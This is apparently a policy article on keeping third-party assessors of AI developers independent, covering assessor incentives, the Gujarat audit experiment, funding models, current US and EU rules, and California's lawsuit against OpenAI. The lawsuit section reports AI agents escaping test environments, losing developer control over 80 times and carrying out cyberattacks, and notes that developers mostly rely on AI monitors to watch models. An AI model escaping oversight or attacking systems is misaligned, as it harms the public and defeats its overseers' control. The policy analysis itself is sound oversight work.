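A law requiring every developer to accept review would still leave open who does the reviewing. In most industries, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. AI developers mostly choose their assessors too, and even an assessor that charges nothing needs the developer's permission to access the model.

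### How independence fails

Suppose an assessor finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, it loses the developer's future work with probability *p*, and that work is worth *F*. If it keeps quiet, someone discovers this with probability *q*, and the assessor then loses *L* in fines, accreditation and reputation. An assessor that cared only about its own interests would keep quiet whenever

*p* × *F* > *q* × *L*.

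Most assessors also care about other things, and many AI assessors took up the work because the technology worries them. But the pressure still exists, and *q* is low in this field because outsiders rarely get the access needed to repeat a review.

For an AI assessor, *F* includes access as well as fees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models, and the computing it gets free, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate Astra before release, but it got four. According to AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. If it had refused the terms, it probably could not have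 tested the model at all.

A developer can also get a lenient review without anyone being dishonest. Suppose three honest assessors each have a 60 per cent chance of failing a borderline developer. If their judgements are independent, and the developer can consult all three in confidence and publish only the best result, its chance of passing rises from 40 per cent to about 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). Naturally lenient assessors will then get more work. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies shopping around, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

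Selling consulting to the audited company adds to *F*. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing third-party audits for AI, cites research in which financial auditors did worse audits when their clients showed interest in buying other services from them. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the company and about $27 million for other work.

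Anthropic's first embedded assessors come from Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to NPR, Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to companies, and neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that this has influenced the assessors, but their colleagues have a commercial reason to want them to soften any criticism of Anthropic.

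### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For this study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measuring what it releases into air and water.

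The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

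All 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat took part, for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
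- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not the dates.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

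Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules. At these plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-check readings.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. After allowing for true pollution, auditors also reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those under the old rules, closing at least half of the gap. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets. The new rules therefore made the same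 firms more truthful, rather than replacing bad firms with good ones.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, though weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped on their own. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors. The package still makes sense in terms of the inequality, because random assignment brought *p* close to zero, back-checks raised *q*, and better-paid work increased *L* for auditors.

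### What frontier AI could copy

A central pool would be the easiest part to copy, because it works as well for five developers as for 500. The fee has to cover the cost of the work, because an assessor with too small a budget will skip tests no matter who pays.

Random assignment is harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, and they all did roughly the same job. Frontier AI has only a few capable assessors. Their skills differ, so sending a biology specialist to review the security of model weights would achieve little. A public body could instead choose among the assessors qualified in each subject. The developer could object to a choice for a stated reason, such as the assessor's current work for a rival, but could not propose a replacement.

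Even then, *p* would not fall to zero. Assessors would keep dealing with the same few developers, and a developer that couldn't dismiss an assessor could still answer questions slowly or limit access to the evidence. Whoever appoints the assessor therefore also needs to set the terms of access.

Back-checks would suit factual findings. A second team could again pull the list of 212 accounts from the invented developer's access system, or repeat the unannounced drill. Suppose the first assessor skipped five tests and reported them as done. If the second team repeated each test with 20 per cent probability, it would have about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of repeating at least one of the five. A government institute could do this work if no other private assessor were free.

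Accuracy payments should cover facts, not judgements. A second visit can estimate the true value of a pollution reading, but two good assessors can honestly disagree about whether a model poses a low risk of automating research. Paying assessors to agree with a second opinion would encourage them to guess what the second assessor would say.

The results also depended on enforcement, which the experiment didn't add. Gujarat's regulator already punished violations often. Its files on the plants in the study record 4,269 actions from 2008 to 2011, ranging from warning letters to cutting off the electricity. Truthful reports helped it choose better targets. An honest report on an AI developer may change little if nobody with authority acts on it.

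### Who pays AI assessors now

Donors pay for much of the work. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have let it use their models for free. It took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and NPR reports that it takes no payments from AI companies' employees either. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

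This policy removes the fee from *F* but leaves access in it. It also makes METR dependent on donors, who may lose interest or have views of their own about AI. Few other organisations could raise as much. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, relies on investors instead. It raised $40 million in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It said it does so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". METR and other non-profits planned to pay for their own pilots at Anthropic.

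### Other sources of money

In a pooled scheme, every developer pays a levy into a fund that none of them controls. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes such a scheme, with all examination fees passing through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also limit the share of an assessor's revenue that could come from any one developer, and adjust the limit to the size of the market. Without that adjustment, a limit could be impossible for specialist assessors to meet. If an assessor earned all its income in equal parts from five developers, each would provide 20 per cent, which is double a 10 per cent limit.

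Insurers could also pay the assessor, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a partial parallel, a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings diverged more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. But an insurer doesn't cover losses above the limit of its policy. If it has insured a developer for up to $500 million, it has reason to find out how likely a theft of model weights is, but it loses the same amount whether the theft causes $1 billion or $50 billion in damage.

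An assessor paid with public money, like the UK's AI Security Institute, doesn't depend on the developer for funding but is still exposed to political pressure. A government may want its national companies to do well. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A state auditor who recommended stopping a release would threaten the state's own revenue.

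Brundage and colleagues propose supervising the assessors through an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to register the auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and discipline them. It is a private non-profit corporation, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its rules. The AI version would likewise need government approval for its standards and could revoke an assessor's accreditation.

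Inspections of this kind raise *q* and *L* but do not change *p*, because American companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In Gujarat, auditors could already lose their certificates and could audit the same plant for at most three years, but these rules achieved little when hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Supervisors of AI assessors would therefore have to repeat some of the assessors' work.

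### What the current rules require

The table compares five sets of rules, including New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| Rules and timing | Who chooses the assessor | Standard | Access | What becomes public | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, with outside tests before release | The developer | The code, and risk limits that the developer defines | Agreed with the developer, which should provide enough for the tests | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | None for breaking the code itself |
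| EU AI Act, with Commission powers since August 2026 | The Commission, which may appoint independent experts | A legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | Documents, interfaces and source code | No general duty to publish findings | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer, if it uses one | The developer's own framework | Up to the developer | The framework, and the extent of outside evaluation of each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
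| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, if it uses one | The developer's own framework | Up to the developer | The framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | The developer | The developer's own internal controls | Up to the developer | Up to the developer | None in law |

Companies can decline to sign the EU's code, as Meta did in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to them. A company that signs must bring in qualified outside evaluators for each systemic risk unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company searched early and could not find anyone suitable. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while assessors are scarce, but a company that offers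 unattractive terms might find that nobody suitable applies.

The Commission doesn't need the developer's consent to investigate. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, either on its own or through experts it appoints. It can fine a company that refuses access. It's the only body in the table that both chooses the assessor and uses a standard the developer didn't write, although it has had these powers only since August.

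SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the security of unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum for either. A developer could probably comply by saying that it uses third parties very little. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly independent audit.

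Newsom signed two further laws concerning assessors in September 2026. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The term "independent verification organisation" comes from Fathom, a policy non-profit that proposed in 2025 that governments should license such organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight verifiers could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. Shortly after Newsom signed them, NPR reported that no law yet required developers to undergo outside evaluation, so the new laws will first affect who can do the checking.

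That is due to change in Illinois, where SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The bill would give independent verification organisations a central role. Fathom helped to draft the bill, and OpenAI has expressed support for the provision on verification organisations.

The White House Accord is the least demanding. CNBC noted that the push for outside evaluators had left open who would fund them, what they could see and whom they would report to. The one-page agreement didn't settle these questions. President Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI itself chose all four assessors it has engaged under the accord.

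### Does holding developers to their own text weaken it?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover adherence to a framework, but neither gives an assessor a legal basis for finding the framework itself too weak. ARI criticizes state framework laws in general for this, and the criticism probably applies to the Illinois audits too, unless the auditor can use a standard other than the developer's own. The Accord covers whether a company's controls work as the company intended, which is also a form of adherence. Under the EU's code, signatories must also assess whether their frameworks remain adequate, but they do this themselves. The Commission can reach its own view of their adequacy under the AI Act.

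A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. If a developer expects a 2 per cent chance each year of breaking a commitment to keep weights safe from organised criminals, the maximum fine of $1 million implies an expected penalty of $20,000 a year, which it could avoid by leaving the commitment out. That sum is trivial for a large developer, but the publicity and lawsuits after a breach might not be, so a cautious lawyer would advise vaguer wording.

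There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Most of the changes Zhu found to existing commitments in developers' frameworks weakened, removed or relocated those commitments, but competition could explain that too. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for legal compliance, and they could put modest, enforceable promises there while keeping ambitious ones in their better-known frameworks. However, when Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits, it moved them into the compliance document. California also discourages developers from quietly weakening their commitments, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

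ARI's remedy is a federal minimum that the regulator updates regularly and never lowers. A developer could then gain nothing by promising less. The regulator could raise the minimum when one developer showed that a stronger measure was feasible, which would spread good practice. But a company that invented an expensive way of protecting model weights might keep it secret to avoid having to use it everywhere, or might publicise it in the hope of burdening its rivals.

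### California sues OpenAI

The first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by AI agents shows how enforcement works without any of these arrangements. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The complaint notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety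 Failures* (2026) points out that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state makes two claims, neither directly under SB 53. The first is under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Much of this claim concerns adherence. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, and the state says the company broke its own internal policies. The second claim, public nuisance, is closer to adequacy. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, an argument that doesn't depend on what OpenAI had promised.

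OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since the hack OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct misaligned behaviour, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He added that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

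OpenAI has a point about other developers, since Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its models. Four advocacy groups had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together that month, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But rivals' failures don't show whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true. OpenAI's defence also cites the independent reports. An assessor that volunteers for a narrow investigation should expect the company to use its report in court, and should state the limits of its conclusions so that a court can understand them.

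California and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has disclosed. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published new rules for disclosing incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency. If the state's account is right, an embedded assessor who could read the incident log might learn things that the attorney general could not find out by subpoena.

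The state wants a court order for safer testing, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted only the 80 or so incidents, the penalties for the two named defendants would total about $400,000. If it counted every misled customer, the total would be far higher, but the order and the surrender of profits are likely to matter more. No court has ruled on the allegations. A judgment could take years, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models and probably the test environment.

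### Government examiners or private assessors

ARI argues that government should examine developers from the start, because there is no healthy market of private assessors. It bases its proposal on the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams of supervisors for the largest banks. One federal team would test the models, and another would examine the developer's practices. In ARI's view both are necessary, because tests can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did not respond, while examinations can reveal that the developer never ran its evaluations. A government can compel access and act on what it finds. ARI also argues that the government should never delegate the judgment of adequacy. It considers this a question of public policy, because deciding how much risk is acceptable affects people who never agreed to bear it.

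Government examiners have weaknesses too. They have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers, usually for less money. They can be secretive. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks model releases on unspecified criteria. They may also be reluctant to harm an industry that public budgets depend on.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both non-profit and commercial, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. Private assessors can specialise and change their methods without waiting for new regulations. They can also provide information that is useful to an inspector before a first visit. For example, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that evaluators including METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI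 systems to monitor the models they test, or simply instruct the models to behave.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) concludes that having a public body appoint private assessors reduces conflicts of interest and draws on a wider range of skills. But this arrangement adds bureaucracy that may delay audits, and private assessors may get less access than officials would. Conflicts of interest can still arise if the assessor sells the developer other services, so the appointing body would have to forbid such sales during the appointment and for some time afterwards.

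ARI would introduce private assessors gradually. At first, the government would conduct every examination. Once it had certified that enough accredited assessors existed for a given risk, each developer would face two examinations for that risk, one by the government and one by an assessor of the developer's choice. Later, the developer would choose one private assessor and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, and an assessor that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. This resembles Gujarat's back-checks, except that the two examiners might both miss the same problem. ARI would therefore have the government keep doing some examinations itself at every stage and keep making all judgements of adequacy.

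The case for beginning with government is stronger while there are so few developers, because a small agency could examine all of them. It is weaker where the government can't hire the experts, because a supervised private assessor is better than an official who can't follow the evidence. For weight protection, the work could be split fairly naturally between an agency and a security firm. The agency would choose a firm with no other business at the developer, pay it from a levy on all developers, and repeat about a fifth of its tests without warning. The firm would report whether the controls worked against organised criminals. The agency, which can consult intelligence services about who is trying to steal the weights, would decide whether organised criminals were the right attackers to plan for.
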